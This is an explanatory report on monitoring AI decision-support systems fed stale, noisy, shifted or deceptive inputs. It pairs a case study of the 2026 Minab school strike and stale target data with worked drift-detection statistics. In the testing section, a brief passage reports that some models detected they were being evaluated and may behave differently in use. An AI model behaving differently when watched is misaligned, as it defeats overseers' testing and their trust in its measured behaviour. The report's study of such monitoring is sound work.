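# Monitoring the reliability of deployed AI decision support when inputs are deceptive, noisy or degraded

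## What is AI decision support, and how do bad inputs make it unreliable?

A decision-support system is software that gives people predictions, rankings, summaries or recommendations and leaves the decision to them. Armed forces use such systems to sort intelligence and rank possible targets. Hospitals use them to flag patients at risk, warn of drug interactions and suggest treatments. Militaries have used decision-support software since the 1970s, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), and the early versions worked through complex decision trees. Current versions instead learn patterns from large amounts of data. Both kinds can give bad answers when the information they receive is bad.

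The US military's Maven Smart System, a product of the software company Palantir, is an example of AI decision support used on a large scale. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, credited it with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the number for the first 24 hours at more than 1,000, ten times what was possible before Maven. These figures measure speed and volume, not how many of the recommendations were right.

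### Support and autonomous action

Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, divide the work of AI decision-support systems into describing (filtering and flagging information), predicting (forecasting enemy movements, for example) and recommending (nominating a target or proposing a course of action). An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention once someone has activated it, so if it mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks unless something stops it. The same mistake by a decision-support system leads to harm only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) likewise holds that decision-support software may pass its output to a weapon without making the arrangement an autonomous weapon, as long as a human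 decides.

A system can go from supporting decisions to making them without anyone rewriting its software. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot missile system, which has a manual mode, where an operator decides whether to engage, and an auto-fire mode, where the system engages on its own. Users' habits can have the same effect. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, cite press reports that Israeli forces oversaw the output of the Lavender and Gospel targeting systems extensively before October 2023 and much less afterwards.

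Medicine has a legal version of this boundary. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which software is exempt from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the maker must not intend the software to "replace or direct" a clinician's judgment, and the clinician must be able to review the basis for each recommendation. Software for urgent decisions fails the review condition because the clinician is unlikely to have time. Decision support also includes regulated devices, such as a program that marks a suspicious nodule on a scan but leaves the diagnosis to a radiologist.

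### The path of one recommendation

Suppose a system recommends that a commander treat a truck outside a village as a rocket launcher. It bases this recommendation on a drone camera, a radar, intercepted radio traffic, and a database that identifies each nearby building. The camera may be out of focus, and the database entry may be three years old.

Data fusion then merges the sources into one picture. Aalok Mehta of CSIS calls Maven "essentially an overlay" that combines sensor data, intelligence on enemy troops, satellite imagery and information on deployments (quoted in Al-Monitor, 2026). The accuracy of the picture depends heavily on how the software resolves disagreements between sources, and outsiders mostly have to guess how it does this. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) conjectures that older systems probably just display the output of the most confident sensor,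 perhaps with a count of how many others agreed. If so, a wrong reading from one confident sensor would be displayed over correct readings from two less confident ones.

Fusion software can also overstate a probability by counting the same evidence more than once. Probasco and colleagues warn that a single sensor can flood the data stream, so that people and computers rely on it too heavily. If a report is three times as likely when the truck is a launcher as when it isn't, one such report raises the probability from 50% to 75%, and five independent reports raise it to 99.6%. Five reports of the same glimpse from the same camera are worth only one, so the probability should stay at 75%, but software that treats them as independent will put it at 99.6%.

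Next, a model classifies the truck. It may get this wrong if the input is unlike its training examples. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *AI Systems Engineering and Reliability Technologies*, deep neural networks, the main technique behind modern AI, break down on inputs that are noisy, unfamiliar or deliberately deceptive, which makes such systems hard to validate for national security.

The display affects what a commander learns from a forecast. Probasco and colleagues compare two ways of wording one. The first screen gives a 90% chance of an uprising. The second reports that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators, which lets the reader ask whether this case resembles the past ones. The FDA recommends that the output also show the clinician any "missing, corrupted, or unexpected input data values". Without that information, the user can't tell from the screen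 whether an answer is well founded or a guess.

The person comes last and may know something absent from the data, such as that local farmers carry irrigation pipes on trucks like this one. The person may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence against it. Blanchard and Bruun list this bias as a factor that makes false information from these systems more dangerous.

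### Five kinds of input problem

| Input problem | Military example | Medical example |
|---|---|---|
| Stale: once true, now out of date | A target database lists a building under its former use | A record lists a drug that the patient stopped taking last month |
| Missing: absent when the system needs it | A unit with poor communications stops reporting its position | Nobody ordered a blood test that the risk score needs |
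| Noisy: distorted by random error | Haze blurs a satellite image | A loose electrode disturbs a heart trace |
| Shifted: unlike the data behind the model | A model that learned from flood images of Houston receives images of Germany | A model from one hospital meets much older patients at another |
| Deceptive: shaped to cause an error | An enemy sets out inflatable tanks for satellites to find | A patient invents symptoms to obtain opioids |

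The silent unit and the Houston model come from Probasco and colleagues; the other entries are simple illustrations. The next section covers the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, where stale data is also the issue.

Degraded inputs are stale, missing or noisy without anyone intending to mislead. Deceptive inputs come from someone who wants the system or its user to err, and who can try again if the first attempt fails. Shifted inputs may be accurate in every pixel or lab value, but the model still does badly because it was trained on a different kind of data. Real cases can fit more than one category. For instance, an enemy who jams a radio link causes missing data on purpose.

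### What reliability means

Blanchard and Bruun use the International Organization for Standardization's definition of reliability, under which a system is reliable if it functions as intended for a given time in a given environment. For decision support, this means accuracy, calibration and availability.

Accuracy is how often the outputs match the correct answers, which engineers call the ground truth or labels. Calibration is how closely the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 vehicles that a well-calibrated system identifies as launchers with 90% confidence, about 90 are launchers. Availability is whether an output arrives when the person needs it. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. If it is right 80% of the time but always reports 99% confidence, users can't use that figure to tell which one in five answers is wrong.

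All of this holds only within the system's operating conditions, the stated range of inputs and circumstances in which someone has shown it to work. The range might be, for example, daylight images from one type of sensor, or adult patients with a complete set of blood tests. A published accuracy figure describes performance within that range and doesn't apply outside it.

### Why testing beforehand cannot settle it

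Tests before deployment can establish a system's operating conditions, but they cannot keep the system within them. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that most such tests take place in controlled environments that leave out the dynamics of real use. AI outputs also typically vary, even when the input is the same. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use.

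Sample size also limits what testing can show. If a system handles 1,000 test cases without an error, testers can be 95% confident only that its true error rate is below about 0.3%. An error rate of 0.3% would mean 39 errors in 13,000 uses, though this is an illustration and not an estimate of Maven's record. The bound also applies only to cases from the same population as the test set. Military testers struggle to get representative test cases because, as Probasco and colleagues note, adversaries try to conceal their most valuable and often rarest capabilities.

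Conditions also change after a system is tested. Probasco and colleagues note that models with a good record of predicting shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits.

### Three forms of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system receives and the data its developers used to build and test it. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three forms. Here, x is the input, y is the correct answer, and p is probability, so p(y | x) is the probability of each answer given the input.

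In covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same, so the system receives a different mix of cases. Suppose a model that finds vehicles in aerial images is right 95% of the time over towns and 80% over farmland. On a test set where 80% of the images show towns and the rest show farmland, its accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%. In a region where only 30% of the images show towns, its accuracy falls to 84.5%, even though it is as accurate as before on each type of image.

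In label shift, p(y) changes while p(x | y), what each kind of case looks like, stays the same. Dolin and colleagues give the example of seasonal flu. Suppose a model flags 90% of patients who have flu and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't. In winter, when 200 of every 1,000 patients have flu, it produces 180 correct flags and 80 false ones, so 69% of its flags are right. In summer, when 20 of every 1,000 have flu, it produces 18 correct flags and 98 false ones, so only 16% are right. Overall accuracy is 90% in both seasons, so tracking accuracy alone would not reveal the change.

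In concept drift, the correct answer for a given input changes, so p(y | x) changes while p(x) stays the same. Suppose a new guideline lowers the blood pressure at which doctors should start treatment from 140 to 130, and 150 of every 1,000 patients have readings between the two. A model that followed the old rule perfectly is now wrong about those 150, so its accuracy drops from 100% to 85% even though the patients and their readings haven't changed.

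These differences determine which changes a monitor can detect. Covariate shift changes the inputs, so comparing old and new data can reveal it without ground truth. Pure concept drift leaves the inputs unchanged, so detecting it requires ground truth. Dolin and colleagues write that ground truth after deployment is "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". They add that tests for covariate shift assume a stable p(y | x), which typically can't be verified without explicit testing. Several shifts can also happen at once when a model moves to a new hospital, which may well have older patients, more disease and different treatment rules.

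### The state of monitoring practice

Rao and colleagues sort the monitoring of deployed AI into six categories:

- functionality: whether the system continues to work as intended
- operational: whether service stays consistent across the infrastructure
- human factors: whether the system is transparent to its users and its outputs are of high quality
- security: where the system is vulnerable to attacks and misuse
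- compliance: whether it adheres to laws, standards and guidelines
- large-scale impacts: whether it promotes "human flourishing"

Functionality matters most for bad inputs because it includes both loss of accuracy and drift. Security covers deceptive inputs, operational monitoring covers availability, and human factors covers whether users notice errors. Compliance is relevant to the rules on updates and responsibility, while large-scale impacts are mostly a separate subject.

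The categories are based on three workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. The workshops drew 33 federal experts, 26 outside experts and 157 participants from a NIST consortium. These add up to 216, but the report also gives a total of over 250. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements into themes. The report describes what practitioners find difficult but doesn't measure how often deployed systems fail. It focuses on generative AI, which produces text or images, though Rao and colleagues consider the concepts relevant to other machine learning.

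They found that best practices, validated methods and common terminology are all still "nascent". Participants described a lack of standards to monitor against and a shortage of good ground truth, and said they needed baselines and thresholds to show when a system has got worse. One asked how to monitor in an "air-gapped, secure environment", meaning one with no connection to outside networks, which is a practical problem for classified military systems. Who should do the monitoring is also still an open question. Medicine appears to be no further along. A review cited by Dolin and colleagues found that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

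The NIST report covers deception only briefly. The only barrier it lists specifically under security is detecting deceptive behaviour by the AI system itself, such as a model that acts differently when observed. Its definition of security monitoring covers adversarial attacks, which include inputs planted by an outsider, but the report does not list such inputs as a separate challenge.

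## What does the 2026 strike on a school in Minab show about stale data?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. A preliminary US military investigation found that American forces had hit the school by mistake with a Tomahawk cruise missile, according to The New York Times (2026). The building had once been part of the neighbouring Revolutionary Guards naval base, and US target data still labelled it as military. The label had once been correct, so this is a case of stale data rather than deception. Most of the detail comes from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters, because the Pentagon has withheld its findings.

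Counts of the dead differ. Amnesty International (2026) reports that Iranian authorities put the total at 168. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to Cohen's CNN article *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Airwars, a London group that tracks harm to civilians, identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children, and estimates the total at 157 to 168, according to *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, an Associated Press (AP) reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer. A UN fact-finding mission reported at least 156 deaths, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026).

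### How the label went out of date

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the base in a single compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In the images, The New York Times also found that the watchtowers near the building were gone, a sports field had appeared on the asphalt, and the walls were now blue and pink.

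Anyone could have found the school using public sources. Its play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, and a Reuters investigation in The Business Standard, *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, traced its website. Images from December 2025, about two months before the strike, appear to show people playing in the yard, according to a CNN report summarized by China's state news agency Xinhua in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (Yuan, 2026).

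One American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool had no link to the official database that the military uses to develop targets. Commanders never received the information, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

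The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If that is right, the pictures dated from about 2019, three years after the fence went up, and should have shown the fence and the separate entrance, so their age can't be the whole explanation. The label was older than the pictures and probably shaped how people read them. Albergotti (2026) points out in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that reviewers who had outdated information and didn't compare new images with old ones had little reason to doubt that the area was military.

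To explain why the entry lasted so long, the blogger dolos guesses in *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* that the whole base entered the database before 2013, and that planners then added this building as an aim point in a contingency plan that went unused for years. This is conjecture, but it fits the rest of the record. The New York Times also reports that Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon agency that supplied the label. The DIA had concentrated on Iran's missiles, and on China and North Korea.

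### What MIDB, MARS and Maven do

The official target database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry, so an entry stays the same until someone changes it. Its replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), is supposed to automate this work but is years behind schedule. The DIA oversees both. The Decoder reports that at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one, and that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. The Minab entry wasn't an isolated case, since some target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

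The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the Maven Smart System merges data from many sources into one picture, identifies which friendly unit is best placed to strike a target, and proposes how to do it, including the angle of attack and the munitions. The system can also suggest targets and help staff rank them. Albergotti reports that planners can click and drag to do in minutes what used to take hours or days, and that Anthropic's language model Claude scans and summarises documents for the system.

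None of those functions shows whether a database entry is still true. Merging sources may hide the problem, since a label from before 2013 and a new drone image can appear on the same map. The AI in these systems is also used mostly to find unknown or moving targets. Former military leaders told Albergotti that the Minab base would have been a "deliberate" target, one that planners choose in advance, and that it probably came from a list the US had compiled over decades.

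### The warnings and the missing checks

According to Yuan's summary of CNN's report of 7 July, both MIDB and MARS carried clear warnings that staff had to update the information on Iranian targets before using it. The New Arab, citing the same report, describes alerts inside the Pentagon's target-development platform. Senior commanders approved the strikes anyway. *US Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings' on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026) reports that two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", because they didn't want to delay the target lists.

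CNN's sources said Pentagon leaders put heavy pressure on staff to produce targets quickly, both before the war and for weeks after it began. Officers and analysts responded by first updating "high-level" targets, which were the missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile equipment that posed the most direct threat to US forces. Many lower-level entries, including the one for the school, stayed as they were.

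That order makes sense for protecting troops, but it is a poor way to judge which stale entries endanger civilians. A missile aimed at a launcher that has moved may hit empty ground, while one aimed at a building that has changed use hits whoever is now inside. Updating the launchers first would have been much safer if the other entries had stayed off the strike list until someone updated them.

The warning was also very general. Yuan's account implies that it applied to Iranian targets as a group. If so, commanders couldn't have used it to identify which of them had become a school. The analyst's 2019 note contained that information, but it was in a tool that the target developers didn't use. Commanders knew that their data was old but not where it was wrong, which probably made the warning easier to dismiss.

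Target vetting, a check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, might have closed this gap. US doctrine makes vetting optional, but a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign. US Central Command, which ran the war, reviewed targets beforehand, but The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether vetting took place.

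Albergotti's sources describe one more look at each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If reviewers notice an anomaly, they can ask for computer vision software to compare satellite images and search for changes. But the software runs only after a person has become suspicious, and at Minab the stale label gave people no cause for suspicion. Running the comparison on every building whose entry was more than, say, a year old would not have required anyone to become suspicious first.

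The Pentagon also keeps "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who used to work in the Pentagon office that updated them, told AP that colleagues knew the list was out of date and that staff cuts under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had stopped the updates. Bloomberg later reported that the Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm teams by about 90%, and Central Command's team from ten people to one. According to a summary in the Ukrainian outlet Focus (Kalinin, 2026, *Удар США по школе в Иране*), nobody from that team checked the Minab site before the strike.

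### The morning of the strike

News reached the school that bombs had begun falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. Teachers phoned parents to ask them to collect their children. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country would close. Iranian authorities put the first strikes around Minab at roughly 10:45, when some pupils were still waiting.

Newswav reports that satellite images show at least six precise strikes inside the naval compound and a seventh that appears to have hit the school directly. Accounts of the number of missiles differ. Bloomberg's sources said two Tomahawks hit the school and the ground beside it, Just Security describes three strikes, and AP could not verify a number. The UN mission concluded that the missile was aimed at the school building. That fits the stale-data explanation, because the missile went where planners had sent it and a more accurate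 one would have hit the same building.

### Speed and accuracy

Sources disagree about whether the figure of roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours counts targets struck or targets suggested. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, writes that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help. The Decoder reports that Maven, with Claude inside it, suggested roughly 1,000. The difference matters because the share of suggestions that people rejected would be some evidence of how much their review was worth, but neither account gives that share.

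The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says that adding language models raised Maven's capacity from around 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, and that the ability to cross-check is eroding as a result, according to GZERO Media (2026). Spread evenly over a day, 5,000 targets is one every 17 seconds, compared with one every 86 seconds for 1,000.

The pace of operations on the day explains less about Minab than these numbers suggest. The building was a fixed target that had been in the data for years, so the time to check it was before the war. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 analysts each need half an hour to recheck a site. They could recheck 1,000 sites in one ten-hour day, or in ten such days if each site took five hours. The full list was surely longer than 1,000, but the New York Times reports that the DIA and its sister agency for satellite imagery have dozens or even hundreds of analysts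 at the military's combatant commands. Rechecking the list therefore doesn't look impossible, and other work seems to have taken priority.

Pentagon data that Bloomberg reported in 2024 showed that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) repeated these figures after the strike, but they describe an earlier version of Maven and don't show how well it works now. They also measure a different skill from the one that was missing at Minab. Software can correctly identify a building without having any way to know whether sailors or schoolchildren use it.

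### The dispute over AI's role

Many critics blamed AI in the first days after the strike. Officials involved in the inquiry told the New York Times in March that investigators had considered this and thought it unlikely. They attributed the strike to a common human error in wartime. Albergotti's sources also blamed the human analysts who had missed the changes in the images or failed to enter them in the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been less likely to make this mistake, since a simple internet search could have found the school.

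Bloomberg's account in September was more critical of the software. It drew on Pentagon officials with direct knowledge of the internal investigation and, in Kalinin's summary, attributed the strike to faulty intelligence, outdated satellite images and excessive trust in Maven. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to identify old or contradictory intelligence on its own. Palantir responded that it isn't responsible for the source data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike.

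The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The March sources addressed whether an AI system had chosen the school or misread an image, and nobody has produced evidence that one did. Bloomberg's sources described people who relied on Maven for a check it wasn't making. Palantir and the officials could both be right, since one was defending the software and the others were describing the staff. If so, the staff showed an unusual kind of automation bias, in which people treat the absence of an alert as a sign that the data is sound.

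How much this contributed is hard to judge. "Some staff" may not include anyone who handled the Minab target. The claim is also hard to reconcile with CNN's report, because commanders who had bypassed a warning about old data already knew about the problem without Maven, though the two accounts could describe different people. A lot depends on whether the warnings in MIDB and MARS also appeared on the Maven screens that planners were using, which is unclear from the public accounts. If they did, people overrode them; otherwise, the warnings weren't carried over from one system to another, much like the analyst's note.

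In 1999 the US military made nearly the same mistake without modern AI. Its aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then CIA director, told Congress that database maintenance was a basic part of intelligence work and had suffered because staff were spread thin. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, similarly told the Los Angeles Times that targeting was a dying career field and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

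Some targeting experts want more automation in response, such as a program that compares each target with public services like Google Maps and sends mismatches to a person. Such a program might well have caught this school, but it would add another alert to a process in which commanders had reportedly bypassed existing ones.

### The investigations

The US opened a formal investigation in March, after the preliminary assessment found the US at fault, according to an NPR report on Michigan Public (2026). A general from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the report in April, and Central Command has held it since. Cohen's sources said that by early July the Pentagon had not ordered the last stage of its standard damage review, in which analysts examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence. One US official said the investigation was meant to replace that stage. Another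 source said the two could have run at the same time.

Central Command also let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews. Cohen's sources thought the material could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes on Iran avoid similar mistakes. If so, the restriction kept information about the error's causes from the people most likely to repeat it.

In July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). President Trump, who had at first blamed Iran, told Fox News that he didn't think there could be "a conclusive report". By contrast, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details less than a month after a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021. On 17 September, the UN mission said it had reasonable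 grounds to believe that the US had carried out the Minab strike and that the strike was a war crime (Geo News, 2026, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). Bloomberg's account a few days later still relied on officials who knew about the Pentagon's investigation rather than on a published report.

### Which checks existed, fired and led to action

The analyst's note and the database warnings are the two checks known to have flagged a problem before the strike. Both needed a person to act on them. The database warnings were only advisory, so commanders could still approve a target after its data had expired.

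| Check | Did it raise a problem? | Did anyone act on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's look at the site in 2019 | Yes, the analyst recorded the changes | No, the target database stayed the same |
| Repeated reviews of the building | None reported | No, nobody updated the entry |
| Warnings in MIDB and MARS | Yes, they called for updated data | Partly: staff updated high-level targets first, and commanders bypassed the warnings for others, including the school |
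| Optional target vetting | Unclear whether it took place | Unclear |
| Human review in the last 24 to 48 hours | None reported | Unclear whether anyone asked for an image comparison |
| No-strike list | None reported, and the list was out of date | No |
| Civilian-harm team | No, nobody from the team checked the site | No |
| Detection of stale data by Maven | None reported, though some staff expected it | No |

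## How can a monitor detect that inputs have changed?

The simplest monitors apply fixed rules to each record as it arrives, a practice engineers call data validation. One such rule, a limit on a record's age, might have caught the Minab entry. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 studies by Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), lists wrong formats, missing values and corrupted data among the faults that cause errors in deployed models. It traces these faults to missing constraints on the inputs and to bugs in the software that collects and prepares the data.

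### Rules that need no statistics

The rules below are illustrations. Each catches one kind of fault and lets a related one through.

| Check | Example of a rule | A fault that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Reject a body temperature outside 25–45°C | A wrong but plausible reading of 37°C |
| Format | Require every date as year, month, day | A valid date on the wrong patient's record |
| Missing fields | Withhold a risk score if a blood test is absent | A zero that other software filled in for the absent test |
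| Age of the record | Flag a target entry that nobody has verified for a year | An entry whose date someone refreshed without checking the site |
| Sensor health | Flag a sensor whose reading has not changed for ten minutes | A sensor that slowly loses accuracy |

These checks work on a single record. For example, a temperature of 98.6, entered in Fahrenheit, fails the range check on a Celsius field. The statistical tests in the rest of this section compare groups of records, so they could not have picked out one building with an out-of-date record among thousands of targets.

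How well an age limit works depends on which date it is measured from. If each review of the Minab building had updated that date, the building's entry would have looked recent.

Many organisations write such rules informally. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies, describes engineers who set them by individual judgment and often record them only in chat messages or personal notes. One example is a rule that raises an alert if the share of premium accounts changes by more than ten percent. A change of that size is more likely to be due to chance when there are few accounts, and statistical tests allow for this.

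### Change as a hypothesis test

A hypothesis test assumes that nothing has changed (the null hypothesis) and calculates the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. The monitor raises an alarm if the p-value falls below a level chosen beforehand, usually 5%. This level sets the false alarm rate, which is how often the monitor raises an alarm when nothing has changed. Detection power is the probability that the monitor detects a change of a given size.

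Suppose 2% of records usually lack a certain field, but 3.5% of the latest 1,000 lack it. If nothing has changed, the rate in a batch of 1,000 varies by chance with a standard error of √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000) = 0.0044. The rise of 0.015 is z = 0.015 / 0.0044 ≈ 3.4 standard errors. Chance produces a gap that large, in either direction, about 7 times in 10,000, so the monitor should raise an alarm.

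The same rise in a batch of 100 records gives a z of only about 1.1, which is unremarkable. If the 2% baseline came from just 1,000 earlier records, its sampling error would reduce the larger batch's z to about 2.

### Two tests for whole distributions

A change in a single rate is easy to test, but a feature such as age can change in many ways without its average moving. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares the whole distribution. For every value z, it takes the share of old records at or below z, written F₁(z), and the same share of new records, F₂(z). The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

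D = max |F₁(z) − F₂(z)|

If 40% of a hospital's earlier patients and 55% of its recent ones were aged 60 or under, D is at least 0.15. With 200 patients in each group, the 5% threshold for D is about 0.136, so a gap of 0.15 counts as a change. The same gap would not count with 100 patients in each group, because the threshold would be about 0.19.

The KS test examines one feature at a time, so it can miss a change in how features relate to each other. Suppose heavier patients used to receive higher doses and now receive lower ones. The distributions of weight and dose could each stay the same, so a KS test on either would not detect the change.

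Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features together. It needs a kernel, which is a formula for how similar two records are. A common choice is k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ), which equals 1 for identical records and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by σ. If x and x′ are old records and y and y′ are new ones, then

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

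If the average similarity is 0.6 within each group and also 0.6 between them, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.6 − (2 × 0.6) = 0. If the similarity between groups is 0.5 instead, MMD² is 0.2. To judge whether 0.2 is large, the software pools all the records, splits them at random into two groups, recalculates MMD², and repeats this many times. The p-value is roughly the share of random splits that give a value at least as large as the original.

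### How many records detection takes

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton published an early systematic comparison of these methods, *Failing Loudly* (2018). They took test images from two standard collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs, and altered them in ten ways, including adding faint noise, rotating images and removing examples of one digit. They then counted how often each method detected the change at the 5% significance level.

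A small colour photograph contains about 3,000 numbers, so most of the methods compressed the images before testing them. The best method overall used the image classifier itself to compress them, then applied KS tests to compare the probabilities it output for old and new images. The table gives this method's detection rates.

| Size of the change | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
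|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 14% | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 32% | 82% | 96% | 100% |
| All changes | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |

The method also detected fewer changes when a smaller share of images was altered. With 1,000 images, it detected 84% of changes that affected every image and 54% of those that affected one in ten. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that checking images one by one, called out-of-distribution detection, may work better when only a few are unusual. The FDA has a research project on this approach for medical devices. The approach also suits rare inputs, since a military system that encounters a certain type of launcher twice a month may never collect 1,000 images of it.

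Results on real hospital data are similar. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, built a drift score from KS tests on 34 features of intensive-care patients. They set the alarm threshold using one hospital's data and tested the monitor on batches from a second hospital. It flagged none of the batches of 100 patients, 11% of the batches of 200, and all of the batches of 500. It raised no false alarms on 100 batches of each size from the first hospital.

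Most of those misses happened because the threshold was too high. In batches of 100 or more patients, nearly every batch from the second hospital scored higher than every batch from the first, so a lower threshold could have separated them. But the monitor's designers couldn't have known how low to set it without data from the second hospital, and in real use they would have to set it before the inputs change.

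A hospital with 40 relevant patients a day collects 500 cases in under two weeks, while a clinic that scans five hearts a day needs 100 days. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* concludes that small institutions may have to choose between frequent checks and sensitive ones. Long windows can also dilute a brief change. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) monitored the data behind a model that predicts deaths among patients in seven Toronto hospitals. They found no shift when they treated the COVID-19 period as one block, but with a 14-day rolling window they found one in April 2020, during the first wave.

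Small batches can cause false alarms if the threshold ignores sample size. The population stability index (PSI), common in credit scoring, sorts records into bins and adds up (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share) for each bin. An alarm is commonly set to go off when PSI exceeds 0.2. With ten bins and 50 new records, PSI averages about 0.18 by chance alone. With 200 records, it averages about 0.045.

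Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data that did not change. The PSI monitor raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on an average of 1.6 days with 200 records a day, and on no days with 300.

Singh also shifted the ages in the data by up to 20 years. The KS test detected the largest shifts on up to 90% of days, but MMD with its default kernel detected almost nothing. In Subasri and colleagues' tests on artificial changes to hospital records, however, MMD applied to a model's outputs was the best of the combinations they tried. The best test evidently depends on the data, so a team would benefit from planting known changes in its own records to see which test detects them.

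### The cost of many tests

A monitor that tests one feature at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If it tests 20 independent features at that level, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). The chance is lower if the features are correlated, as height and weight are.

The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each of the 20 tests then uses a level of 0.05 / 20 = 0.25%, which keeps the overall false alarm rate at or below 5%. The correction also makes real changes harder to detect, because a feature must move about 3 standard errors from normal, instead of about 2, to trigger an alarm.

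The rise in missing fields, at 3.4 standard errors, would still trigger an alarm. But if the monitor runs its 20 tests every day for 30 days, the corrected threshold for all 600 tests is about 3.9 standard errors, and the same rise would no longer trigger one. Without the correction, false alarms would be almost constant, and Leest and colleagues list alert fatigue among the main problems practitioners report.

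### Cumulative-sum charts

Testing each day separately also wastes information. Five slightly high days in a row are much stronger evidence of a change than one, but a separate test on each day may find nothing. The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds the evidence up:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is how far today's value lies above normal, in standard deviations, and k is an allowance that the chart subtracts each day. In normal conditions x averages zero, so the allowance keeps pulling S back to zero. After a lasting rise, S climbs, and the chart signals when it passes a limit h. With k = 0.5 and h = 3.5, a run of slightly high days could look like this:

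| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| S | 0 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |

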